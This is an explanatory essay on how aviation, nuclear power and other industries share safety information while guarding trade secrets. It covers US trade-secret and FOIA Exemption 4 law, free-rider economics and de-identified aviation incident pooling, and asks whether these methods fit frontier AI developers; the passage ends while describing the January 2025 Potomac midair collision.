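# How industries share safety information while protecting trade secrets, and whether their methods fit AI

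## What safety information and trade secrets are, and why they collide

Companies that run dangerous equipment or sell dangerous products usually learn about a hazard before anyone else. For example, an airline's pilots might notice that two runways are easy to confuse, or a drug maker might find liver damage in a trial. Other companies could use that knowledge to prevent the same harm, and regulators and the public want it too. But a full account of a failure often reveals how the company makes its product, which the law helps it keep secret from competitors. Aviation, nuclear power, chemicals, medicine, car making and offshore drilling have each had to decide which safety knowledge to share and which know-how companies may keep secret. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same decision.

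### Safety information, know-how and trade secrets

Safety information is knowledge that others could use to prevent harm. It covers hazards, failures, tests, remedies and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). Know-how is knowledge of how to make a product or improve its performance, and it gives a firm its commercial advantage. In AI, the relevant kind is capability know-how, which is knowledge of how to make a model more capable. It includes knowledge of the model's data, training methods and architecture (the design of the network).

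These terms describe what a piece of knowledge is good for. "Trade secret" is a legal status, which US federal law defines in section 1839 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, the title on crimes, though the same chapter also lets owners sue for damages. Almost any financial, scientific, technical or engineering information can qualify, whether it sits in a formula, a computer program or somebody's memory. It has to pass three tests, which the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, lists separately:

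1. The information is actually secret. Other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
2. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. The information has economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

Until 2016, the first test referred to what "the public" knows. Congress then changed the wording to refer to people who could obtain economic value from the information, so a technique that every engineer in the trade knows is not a secret, even if the public has never heard of it. Theft, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy are improper means, but a rival may lawfully take the product apart or work out the method independently. An employee's own skills are not trade secrets. But under the Ninth Circuit instruction, a novel compilation of public facts can qualify, so a company's file of known faults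 could in principle be a trade secret even if every fault in it is public.

The definition of a trade secret does not exclude information about hazards. Suppose a company spends a year finding out that a certain seal fails at high temperature. A rival that read the test report would save that year of work, so the report is valuable as a secret, and if the company has kept it locked away, it may well meet all three parts of the definition. But another plant that uses the same seal needs to read it. Safety information and trade secrets collide because one document can be both. A document that a company gives to a government may also fall into a broader legal category, confidential commercial information, which US agencies may withhold from the public under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act.

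One reasonable argument for letting firms keep secrets is that, without them, a company that pays for an expensive discovery shares the reward with competitors who paid nothing. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) raises this concern about AI and responds with the history of computer security, where companies made the same argument, but openness grew anyway and the industry does not appear to have suffered badly. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows how much the industry would have invested with more secrecy. The response also concerns openness in general, while most of the arrangements that industries have built require much less disclosure.

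### Sharing and reporting

Safety information leaves a company by two main routes, information sharing and incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is continuing and usually voluntary. Companies, researchers and governments exchange information to learn together and prevent harm. The law usually requires incident reporting, which starts when a specific event meets a set definition. Reports go one way, typically from a company to an authority within a fixed time, so that the authority knows what is happening and can oversee it.

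The distinction matters most for near misses. The Frontier Model Forum argues that many near misses will fall below any sensible threshold for mandatory reports and that voluntary channels suit them better. It also warns that if telling peers about a problem triggers a duty to report it to the government, companies will tell their peers less. The Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, so it is likely to favour narrow duties, but its warning is plausible. The drawback of a voluntary scheme is that a company can withhold the near miss that embarrasses it most.

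### Why firms keep quiet

Much of the economic work on this silence comes from cybersecurity, where companies face common attackers and could warn one another cheaply. *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, a June 2015 report by the US Congressional Research Service, put the cost of sharing, including membership of a specialised sharing organisation, at probably under $100,000, and the average cost of a cybercrime incident at $12.7 million. Yet outside experts, not the companies involved, had released most of the details of recent breaches.

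One reason companies withhold safety information is that sharing it gives away lessons they paid for. The companies that would learn most from those lessons tend to be their closest competitors, because they make similar products with similar technology. Safety can also be a selling point. *On closed door AI safety research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a study by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) which found that makers of self-driving cars held back crash data partly because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive edge.

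Liability is another reason companies keep safety information secret. A frank investigation produces a record of what the company knew and when, which an injured person's lawyer could use against the company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, describes how companies and their insurers turn to lawyers before safety engineers, and so bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Its evidence comes from cyber insurance, and it sees no reason why AI would be immune. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured safe harbours, which shield a company from legal consequences when it discloses safety information. But the threat of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to fix faults, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cautions against granting blanket immunity in return for meeting a standard.

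Regulators can have the same chilling effect as courts. If an agency fines companies for the faults they report, a company that looks harder for its own faults risks more fines. Competition law is another worry, because rivals who exchange information about prices or product plans may be colluding. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that genuine safety work between AI companies is unlikely to break US antitrust law. The Department of Justice had already said that it would not treat ordinary sharing of cybersecurity information as anticompetitive, but some companies stayed nervous.

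Executives also fear that admitting a failure will damage their company's reputation and drive away customers and investors. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. The Congressional Research Service found that Target's share price rose 19% in the three months after news of the retailer's 2013 data breach, while Costco's rose 9% and Walmart's fell 3%. One company's share price over three months is weak evidence, and an earlier study by Campbell and colleagues (2003) found that some breaches significantly reduced companies' market value. The fear may be exaggerated, but it can still discourage disclosure because managers act on what they expect to happen. A manager can foresee the harm to her own company, whereas the benefit is an accident prevented at someone else's plant, for which she will get no credit.

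### The free-rider problem in numbers

A company that has got over all of these fears may still prefer to receive information without sharing its own, which economists call free riding. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that can each share some of what they learn from their spending on security. Sharing makes any given level of security cheaper to reach, so both firms can gain. Left to themselves, though, the firms each do better by breaking an agreement to share and relying on the other's spending, and both end up investing too little.

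In this example, which uses invented numbers, companies A and B run similar reactors, and each has discovered a different fault in the equipment. A company that receives the other's record of its fault avoids accidents that would have cost it $5 million on average. A company that sends its record loses $2 million in staff time, legal exposure and lost competitive advantage. The table shows each company's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with neither sharing its record.

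| | B shares | B keeps quiet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A shares** | A +3, B +3 | A −2, B +5 |
| **A keeps quiet** | A +5, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

If B shares, A gets $5 million by keeping quiet and $3 million by sharing. If B keeps quiet, A gets nothing by keeping quiet and loses $2 million by sharing. A is therefore $2 million better off keeping quiet whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both keep quiet and get nothing, although each would have got $3 million if both had shared.

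These numbers vary by industry. Suppose an accident at B would send customers to A, so that sharing A's record, by preventing such accidents, costs A another $4 million in expected business. If the same holds for B, mutual sharing leaves each company $1 million worse off than mutual silence (5 − 2 − 4). Neither company then has a reason to want an agreement, and their silence harms workers and neighbours. Gordon and colleagues note this extra motive for silence but leave it out of their model to concentrate on subtler ones.

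Suppose instead that the public blames the whole industry for any accident, so that the accidents A's record would prevent at B would also have cost A $3 million. Sending the record costs A $2 million and saves it $3 million, so sharing pays even if B never sends anything back. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI companies have this kind of common fate, since one developer's carelessness could devastate the entire industry, and cites commercial nuclear power as the precedent for firms policing one another. It also notes that a firm has less reason to be careful when its competitors bear most of the harm from its accidents.

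A club can also change the choice by sending records only to members that contribute. A then gets 3 if it shares and 0 if it stays silent, so it shares. This works only if the club can tell a member with nothing to report from one that is hiding something, and Gordon and colleagues expected security clubs to find this difficult. The US food industry's centre for exchanging security information closed because its members shared too little.

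### Four choices in drawing the line

Any arrangement for sharing safety information despite these obstacles has to settle what companies share, in what form, with whom, and for what use. Suppose a chemical company finds during a test that a relief valve, which should open by itself when pressure gets too high, has stuck shut. The reactor is empty and nobody is hurt. In the report, the engineer gives the make of the valve and the temperature, and traces the fault to a rubber seal that swelled in a solvent mixture. That mixture gives the company a better yield than its rivals get. The engineer also recommends a different seal and names the technician who skipped the last inspection.

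The company could share the make of the valve, the faulty seal and the remedy, and keep the solvent mixture secret. But another plant cannot judge its own danger without knowing which solvents make the seal swell. Perhaps the company can name the family of solvents and withhold the proportions. If the exact proportions caused the damage, however, the company cannot give that warning without revealing the recipe.

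The company could share the report in several forms. It could send the whole report, or de-identify it by removing whatever would show which person or firm it came from. De-identifying the report protects the technician, but it may not protect the company if everyone in the trade knows who uses such solvents. An industry body could instead publish only a count, such as nine stuck relief valves last year. That reveals no secrets, but readers can't learn from it which seal to replace. Leaving out detail can therefore make the information less useful for preventing another incident. The Congressional Research Service observed that the broad outline of the attack on Target was common knowledge, and that Home Depot then fell victim to a similar one. Nobody knows whether a fuller account would have saved Home Depot.

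Who receives the information affects both how much it helps and what the company risks by sharing it. The valve's manufacturer can correct the fault for all its customers and does not compete with the chemical company. A regulator can order every plant to check its valves, but it can also impose a fine. Competitors can act fastest on their own seals, but they also want the recipe. People who live near the plants bear the risk but can do the least with the technical detail. A sharing arrangement can give different readers different versions. Participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop proposed this for AI, with general findings shared widely and sensitive detail reserved for trusted technical bodies.

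**For what use.** A use restriction lets recipients use information only for stated purposes. Here they might be allowed to use the report only to inspect and replace seals. The competitor could not copy the solvent, and perhaps the regulator could not base a penalty on the report. Trade-secret law gives such a restriction some force between companies. Under the U.S. Code, using a secret without consent is misappropriation if the user acquired it under a duty to limit its use. But a violation is hard to prove. An engineer who has read the recipe cannot forget it, and if her company brings out a similar solvent two years later, it can claim to have developed the solvent independently, which would be lawful.

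The choices depend on one another. A company can share more of the report if it trusts the restriction on use, and will want to share less if it must make the report public.

### Why the question arises for AI

Leading AI developers have become less open about how they build their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what developers disclose, gave them an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though some of the fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies. It found them most secretive about subjects such as training data and computing power. Developers also say that safety findings should be shared. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share some of theirs with one another, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed a formal process for disclosing significant incidents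 to government, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*. Developers can keep their methods secret and share safety findings only to the extent that the two can be separated. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Reuters's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person familiar with the companies' past dealings with outside evaluators, who said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

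## How US law decides which safety records stay confidential

US federal agencies hold many safety records that companies gave them, such as accident reports and drug trial results. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, anyone can ask for these records without giving a reason, and the agency has to release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers two kinds of information that an agency obtains from a company: trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that is "privileged or confidential". The Act does not define "trade secret" or "confidential", so the courts have had to define them. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected a test of confidentiality that lower courts had used for 45 years.

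### What happens to a request

Suppose the chemical company with the stuck relief valve sends its report to a federal safety agency, and a local newspaper asks the agency for a copy. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The agency finds the report and tells the company that somebody has asked for it. A 1987 executive order generally requires this notice when the material may be confidential, so that the company can object.
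2. The agency decides what to release. It has to release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, so it might black out the recipe for the solvent and release the rest.
3. If the agency withholds anything, the newspaper can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court. The judge considers the question afresh, and the agency has to prove that the exemption applies.
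4. If the agency decides to release something that the company wants to keep secret, the company can sue to stop it. Lawyers call this a reverse-FOIA suit.

Castellano (2022), in *FOIA Exemption 4 After Argus Leader And The FOIA Improvement Act*, advises companies to consider that any confidential information they give the government might be published. If someone goes to court to challenge the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) refusal to release a record, the FDA requires the company to join the case, according to Skadden's *Protecting Trade Secrets Disclosed To The FDA* (2018). If the company stays out, the FDA may count that against it when deciding whether to release the record. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential business information without legal authority.

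### The harm test and the lens implants

In *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, set a test for confidentiality that lasted 45 years. A conservation group had asked to see the audits and other financial records that the National Park Service required from companies running concessions in national parks. The court held that the records were not confidential just because the companies did not normally publish them. The agency also had to show that disclosure would probably either make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future or substantially harm the company's competitive position.

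The court reasoned that Congress wrote the exemption to encourage cooperation with the government and to protect companies from competitors. The law required the concession companies to hand over their records, so the government would presumably keep receiving them even if it published them. The court still needed to know whether publication would harm the companies competitively, so it sent the case back for evidence.

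Nine years later the same court applied this test to safety data. Intraocular lenses are disks that surgeons implant in the eye after removing a cataract. The FDA let manufacturers keep selling them during further studies, but required the manufacturers to report adverse reactions and other complications. In 1979 the Public Citizen Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, asked for much of this material, including several thousand adverse reaction reports. The FDA withheld it as trade secrets, which the agency defined to include any compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it.

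The D.C. Circuit rejected that definition in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration* (1983). It held that a trade secret under Exemption 4 is "a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process, or device" that a company uses to make its goods and that results from innovation or substantial effort. The secret must relate directly to production. The court rejected the FDA's definition partly because it left nothing for the exemption's other category to cover. When asked, the government's lawyer could not name any confidential commercial information that would not also be a trade secret. The court also thought that a definition designed for disputes with disloyal employees was poorly suited to deciding what the public may see.

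This definition is much narrower than the one in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, and the court limited it to Exemption 4. A file of known faults might therefore count as a trade secret when a company sues a rival, but not when a newspaper asks the government for it. The Department of Justice's guide to the exemption lists blueprints and drug formulas among the records that courts have accepted as trade secrets. Courts have not accepted general information about how a product performs. In the valve report, the solvent mixture would probably qualify because the company uses it in production, while the account of the swollen seal would not.

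The lens manufacturers still kept most of their records secret. The D.C. Circuit decided that the safety data were commercial because the companies needed them to win approval for their products. It also accepted evidence that publication would let competitors benefit from the manufacturers' expensive testing, and it sent back only seven documents for further review. But the court counted only harm that came from competitors using the information, not harm from embarrassing publicity, for example about violations of safety laws.

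Under this reasoning, a record that merely makes a product look dangerous gets no protection, but one that would help rivals make a safer product may be protected because it is useful to them. Public Citizen ran into this problem in a 1999 D.C. Circuit case, when it sought records of drug applications that companies had abandoned for health or safety reasons. It argued that publishing the records would stop other companies from repeating the mistakes and endangering patients. The court refused to weigh that benefit against the harm to the manufacturer because it thought Congress had already balanced the two when it wrote the exemption.

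### Voluntary reports from nuclear plants

The harm test was hardest to apply to information that companies volunteered. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US nuclear industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collects candid comments from plant employees and circulates reports on safety problems. INPO also gave the reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on condition that the NRC would not share them without INPO's consent. In 1984 a group called the Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC for the reports.

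The case took eight years. According to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), the trial court twice ruled for the NRC, but appeal panels twice sent the case back because the NRC had not proved that disclosure would impair the information it received. The second panel wanted testimony from ordinary plant employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk.

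The full D.C. Circuit then made that testimony unnecessary. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), it voted seven to four to keep the harm test for information that companies must supply, but to apply a simpler test to information they volunteer. Volunteered commercial information is confidential if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. INPO did not customarily release its reports, so they stayed secret.

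The argument for protecting the reports on safety grounds can be set out like this:

1. INPO voluntarily gives the NRC information that helps it prevent accidents.
2. If the public could obtain the reports, INPO would stop supplying them, or plant employees would speak less frankly.
3. The NRC could not get equally good information by compulsion.
4. Publication would therefore leave the NRC less able to prevent accidents.

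The majority relied mainly on the claim, which it called "a matter of common sense", that disclosure would threaten the supply of reports. It did not find that disclosure would make nuclear plants less safe, and the NRC admitted that it had ample legal power to require the reports. That admission weakens the argument, though it weakens some premises more than others.

Few people would dispute that the reports were useful, but it is less clear that INPO would have stopped supplying them. The Critical Mass Energy Project alleged that the NRC had planned much wider mandatory reporting until INPO took on the voluntary system. If so, operators had a good reason to keep cooperating, because stopping could have led the NRC to impose the rules they had avoided. They might still have sent shorter and more guarded reports.

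Compulsion can replace voluntary reporting better for some types of information than for others. If an agency orders a company to hand over existing test results, it will get much the same document as if the company had volunteered it. But an agency can't easily order a control-room operator to give a frank account of his own mistake, because he can leave out the embarrassing part and the agency may never find out. The first trial judge made a similar point when he wrote that compulsion was less conducive to "candor, accuracy, and timeliness". This is the best argument for the result in the INPO case, but the court's rule covers everything that a company volunteers, not just candid accounts.

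Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent cited *Teich v. FDA* (1990), in which the FDA wanted to withhold animal tests and surveys of consumer complaints about silicone breast implants. The manufacturer had submitted all of this material voluntarily, but the trial court ordered its release because the FDA could have compelled the same material. The documents made the product look bad, and Ginsburg observed that companies do not customarily publish such things. Under the majority's rule, that custom could be enough to make the documents confidential.

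The argument's final step, that a less informed regulator makes plants less safe, also needs more support. If the NRC stopped receiving INPO's reports, plants could still warn one another through INPO. Disclosure could also improve safety by letting outsiders check whether the NRC acted on what it knew. Ginsburg thought this kind of public oversight was the whole purpose of FOIA, and she objected that judges would no longer check whether secrecy did any good. The Critical Mass Energy Project also warned that agencies and companies could agree to call a report voluntary to hide it. The majority replied that FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public.

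The Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993) told agencies that a submission was "required" only if they had actually used their authority to demand it. This gave agencies considerable control over what the public could see, because they could give a report stronger protection by requesting it instead of demanding it. The guidance limited this control by treating information as required if a company had to supply it to obtain a contract or licence, even if the company had chosen to apply. The department expected most business information to remain under the harm test.

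### The end of the harm test

The harm test ended with a case about food-stamp payments. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop had received in these payments from 2005 to 2010. After a two-day trial, the judge found that publication could cause the shops some competitive harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered the department to release the figures. The department did not appeal, but the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade association, did and eventually won.

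In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), six Supreme Court justices held that "confidential" has its ordinary meaning of private or secret. Commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The majority found that the statute's words do not require substantial competitive harm, and criticised the 1974 court for relying on congressional testimony about a different bill. It also saw no good reason to define "confidential" differently for volunteered and required information.

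*Argus Leader* extended the idea behind the INPO ruling to records that companies must supply. Secrecy gives companies a reason to keep volunteering reports, but they have to file required reports whether or not the public will read them. The main remaining argument for keeping required reports secret is the harm that publication might do to the company, and *Argus Leader* removed the need to show that this harm would be substantial. Confidentiality may still make required reports franker, but the majority did not ask for evidence of this either.

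Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, agreed that the old test was too strict. The park case had led to days of hearings, a second appeal and another return to the lower court to assess the competition facing two concession companies. But Breyer would still have required "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests, and he feared that officials would otherwise withhold records out of convenience or nervousness.

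Breyer's alternative would not necessarily have opened more safety records. He wanted to count harm that does not come from competitors, such as when disclosure discourages customers from using a firm's products. Embarrassment alone would not be enough, but news of a dangerous defect also drives customers away, and on a literal reading of his test those lost sales might justify secrecy. The 1983 lens decision had ruled out that justification.

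### The law since 2019

*Argus Leader* left open whether the government must promise to keep information private before it can count as confidential. The Department of Justice decided within months that no promise is needed, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader* (2019). Crowell & Moring's *Multiple Post-Argus Decisions Hold No "Assurance of Confidentiality" Required* reports that several trial courts have also refused to require a promise in every case. However, the department's guidance treats information as unprotected if the agency indicated, when the information was submitted, that it would be published. An agency that wants safety reports to be public can therefore strengthen its case for releasing them by stating on the reporting form that they will be published.

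Congress had meanwhile brought back some of the harm requirement through the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016. Under the Act, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. The Act did not apply to the *Argus Leader*'s request, which predated it. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a journalist sought clinical trial records for a muscular dystrophy drug. The Second Circuit held that the interests protected by Exemption 4 are the company's commercial and financial ones, and the FDA won because it and the manufacturer explained how competitors could use the material. The exception for other laws may also weaken the requirement, since an agency can argue that the Trade Secrets Act forbids the disclosure.

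Courts have also examined more closely whether information is commercial. The D.C. Circuit (2023) found that the Bureau of Prisons had not adequately explained why it withheld details that could identify the suppliers of an execution drug. The Bureau had to show that the information was commercial in itself, not just that disclosure might have commercial consequences for the suppliers. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ordered the release of federal contractors' reports on the race and sex of their workforces because such figures are not commercial. Varadarajan (2024) argues in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* that *Argus Leader* has made it easier for firms to hide damaging information, but sees promise in two appeals court decisions that read the exemption more narrowly.

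These rulings probably help requesters less with safety records than with staff statistics or suppliers' names. A manufacturer's test data are commercial under the 1983 decision, and an agency can usually show foreseeable harm if the data would help a rival. The foreseeable-harm requirement should matter more for a record whose release would only embarrass the company. Its limits are still in dispute. In a January 2026 brief, the Farm Labor Organizing Committee (2026) argued that the Department of Labor could not withhold the names of tobacco buyers, which the department had obtained from growers, partly because releasing them would cause no foreseeable harm. The trial court had ruled partly in the union's favour in July 2025, but the case continued.

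### When publication requires compensation

Exemption 4 determines what an agency may withhold, but Congress can still pass a law that makes safety data public. A company may then claim that the government has taken its property. The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered how this requirement applies to safety data.

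Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to register its pesticides. In 1978 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to disclose much of this data to the public and to use one company's data when considering another's application, in some cases requiring the second company to pay the first. Monsanto sued. The Supreme Court held that data can be property under the Fifth Amendment if state law treats them as a trade secret, as Missouri law did. Publishing the data destroys that property because its value depends on secrecy.

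Whether the government owed compensation depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before October 22, 1972 | Pesticide law did not promise confidentiality | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The law promised to protect data that the company had marked as trade secrets | Yes, if the data qualified and disclosure broke the promise |
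| After September 30, 1978 | The law stated how the agency could use and disclose the data | No |

For the most recent data, the Court reasoned that Monsanto knew the conditions and chose to accept them in exchange for permission to sell its pesticides. The conditions also had to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Even for data from the middle period, Monsanto could not block disclosure in advance and had to seek compensation afterwards.

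The Court also distinguished the value of a trade secret from the value of the product. If a competitor uses published data to improve its own pesticide, the company that paid for the research may have lost valuable property and may have a claim. But the company has no such claim for sales it loses because the data reveal harmful side effects, since those lost profits are not the taking of a trade secret.

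*Monsanto* gives legislators a strong reason to state disclosure rules before companies submit their data. A promise of secrecy may encourage companies to share more now, but it can make publishing the data later expensive. It is unclear how far advance notice can protect disclosure rules, because the government cannot always attach conditions to permission to sell a product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Monsanto* to a rule that made raisin growers give up part of their crop. The Court described *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances and information on their hazards. That distinction may matter now that AI developers have begun to challenge disclosure laws on constitutional grounds.

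## Aviation and the pooling of de-identified safety data

US airlines compete for passengers but pool records of their mistakes. Crews report errors, aircraft record data on each flight, and an intermediary removes identifying details and combines the records for all participants to study. This arrangement, called de-identified pooling, lets an airline learn from its rivals' near misses without knowing which airline was involved.

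Pooling helps most with rare faults. If a sensor failed dangerously once in every million flights, an airline that makes 200,000 flights a year would expect one failure every five years, and might dismiss it as a fluke. Fifty such airlines would together expect ten a year. Voss (2012), who then ran the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, gives the example in *Data Sharing* of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its airspeed sensors failed. Voss argues that no single airline had enough data to recognise the danger beforehand. When airlines compared their records after the crash, they found about a dozen similar cases.

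These records seldom contain much know-how. A rival can't learn how an airline sets its fares from a report that two aircraft came too close. (A manufacturer's knowledge of its own designs is more sensitive, as in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX.) The US system concentrates on protecting crews and airlines from punishment and bad publicity because they have more reason to fear these than the loss of know-how.

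### How one near miss enters the system

In April 2024, a pilot reported a near miss on the approach to Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The airliner's collision-avoidance system warned the crew of an aircraft about 300 feet below, apparently a helicopter. The pilot never saw it, and air traffic control had not mentioned it. The crew followed the system's instructions, passed over the other aircraft and landed normally. The pilot suggested keeping airliners further from the helicopters that fly along the river. The pilot's report appears in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a crash near the same airport nine months later.

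The pilot's report went to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which some proposals for AI incident reporting use as a model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set it up in 1976. NASA receives the reports because pilots might hesitate to confess to the FAA, which can punish them. NASA's analysts alert the authorities to critical hazards, merge accounts of the same event, remove identifying details and add the result to a public database. According to the Air Facts Journal, the FAA sees nothing until NASA has removed the identities.

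Under 14 CFR 91.25, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rule, the agency will not use reports made to NASA under the program, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action. The rule does not cover accidents or crimes. The FAA may still open a case if it learns of a mistake from another source, but it has promised to waive the penalty, on certain conditions, if the pilot reported the mistake to NASA. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report their mistakes.

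The crew could also have reported the near miss to their own airline through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). These programs date from 1997, according to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*, and aim to correct problems without punishing people. A committee of representatives from the airline, the FAA and usually the union reads each report. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, if the committee agrees unanimously to accept the report, the FAA will generally take no action against the reporter, and the committee typically works out a remedy. If it rejects the report, the reporter could face FAA enforcement. The committee excludes reports that disclose gross negligence or appear to involve crime, substance abuse or deliberate falsification. Employers cannot discipline people based on accepted reports, and 14 CFR Part 193 protects the reports from public disclosure.

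A third record comes from flight operations quality assurance (FOQA), in which airlines analyse flight-recorder data from routine flights to find events such as collision warnings. This record does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Another regulation, 14 CFR 13.401, bars the FAA from using data from an approved program to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

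The airline can then send its crews' reports and its recorder data to the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS). The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, de-identifies these records, analyses them with radar and weather data, and gives members the combined results. ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. It can use recorder data from more than 32 million flights.

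| Records | Who holds them | When identities come out | Who can consult them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports to NASA (ASRS) | NASA | Before NASA publishes them | Anyone, in de-identified form |
| Reports to the airline (ASAP) | The airline and the FAA's safety branch | Before MITRE pools them | The airline and its review committee |
| Flight-recorder data (FOQA) | The airline | Before MITRE pools them | The airline |
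| The combined store (ASIAS) | MITRE, on behalf of the program | Before members see results | Members, as totals and trends |

Section 40123 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the FAA from releasing voluntarily submitted safety information if the agency finds that release would discourage such submissions and that the information helps it do its safety work. The D.C. Circuit used similar reasoning when it protected the nuclear industry's reports in 1992. In aviation, however, Congress wrote the protection into a statute, so the FAA does not have to show that a pilot's account of a near miss is commercial information.

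### Comparing airlines without naming them

ASIAS also lets an airline check whether it has more safety problems than its competitors. In an invented example, an airline's crews receive 6 collision warnings in 4,000 landings at one airport, or 15 per 10,000. ASIAS shows that all the members together, including this one, received 90 in 90,000, or 10 per 10,000. The airline therefore knows its rate is 50% above the average and can look for the reason. By subtracting its own figures, it can work out that the other members had 84 warnings in 86,000 landings, but not how many each of them had. If the pool had only two members, the same subtraction would reveal the other airline's exact figures, so secrecy depends on having enough members in each comparison.

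PSA Airlines, a regional carrier that flies for American Airlines, used ASIAS to compare its safety data with other carriers'. It measured its own events per 10,000 flights and reviewed the pooled data every month. But new data took three to six months to appear, so PSA could see a trend more easily than a sudden change.

A comparison with the average can also be falsely reassuring. The most serious collision warning, a resolution advisory, tells pilots to climb, descend or otherwise control their vertical speed. Between February 2020 and February 2025, flights near Washington National had 13.9 of these warnings per 10,000, compared with 21.7 nationwide, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the system holds back these warnings when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet, partly to avoid nuisance alarms during landing. The ranking therefore left out encounters close to the runway, where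 the 2025 crash happened.

### Evidence that sharing prevents accidents

Supporters of the US approach can cite the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a government-industry partnership founded in 1997. CAST aimed to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% between 1998 and 2008, and in 2008 it reported a fall of 83%, according to SKYbrary's *Government-Industry Data and Information Sharing Programmes* (2025). In an article that Econlib quotes, the journalist Andy Pasztor attributes the improvement in US air safety to a change of approach in the 1990s, when carriers began to share data and stopped punishing people for the mistakes that reports uncovered.

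It is hard to know how much of the 83% fall in risk came from data sharing. CAST attributed the fall to a set of safety measures that included new cockpit equipment and better training. Shared data probably helped it choose the right measures, but ASIAS started only in 2007 and can explain little of the improvement. Older reporting programs may explain more. The effort also followed a series of fatal crashes in the mid-1990s, and the risk would probably have fallen somewhat after such an unusually bad period anyway. CAST was measuring its own success, and it had no similar group of airlines without the measures to compare against.

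A pool can also miss the mistakes that people prefer not to report. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary incident reports from European commercial pilots. It found that reporting rates varied with the type of mistake, and that learning opportunities were especially lacking when a pilot had made a poor decision. It also found that confidential reporting had positive effects, but it doesn't show whether reporting reduces accidents. Flight-recorder data can fill part of the gap because it captures a dangerous descent even if nobody reports it, but it can't show why the pilot chose to continue.

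### The January 2025 collision

On the evening of January 29, 2025, a PSA Airlines jet flying as American Airlines flight 5342 collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter about half a mile from Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

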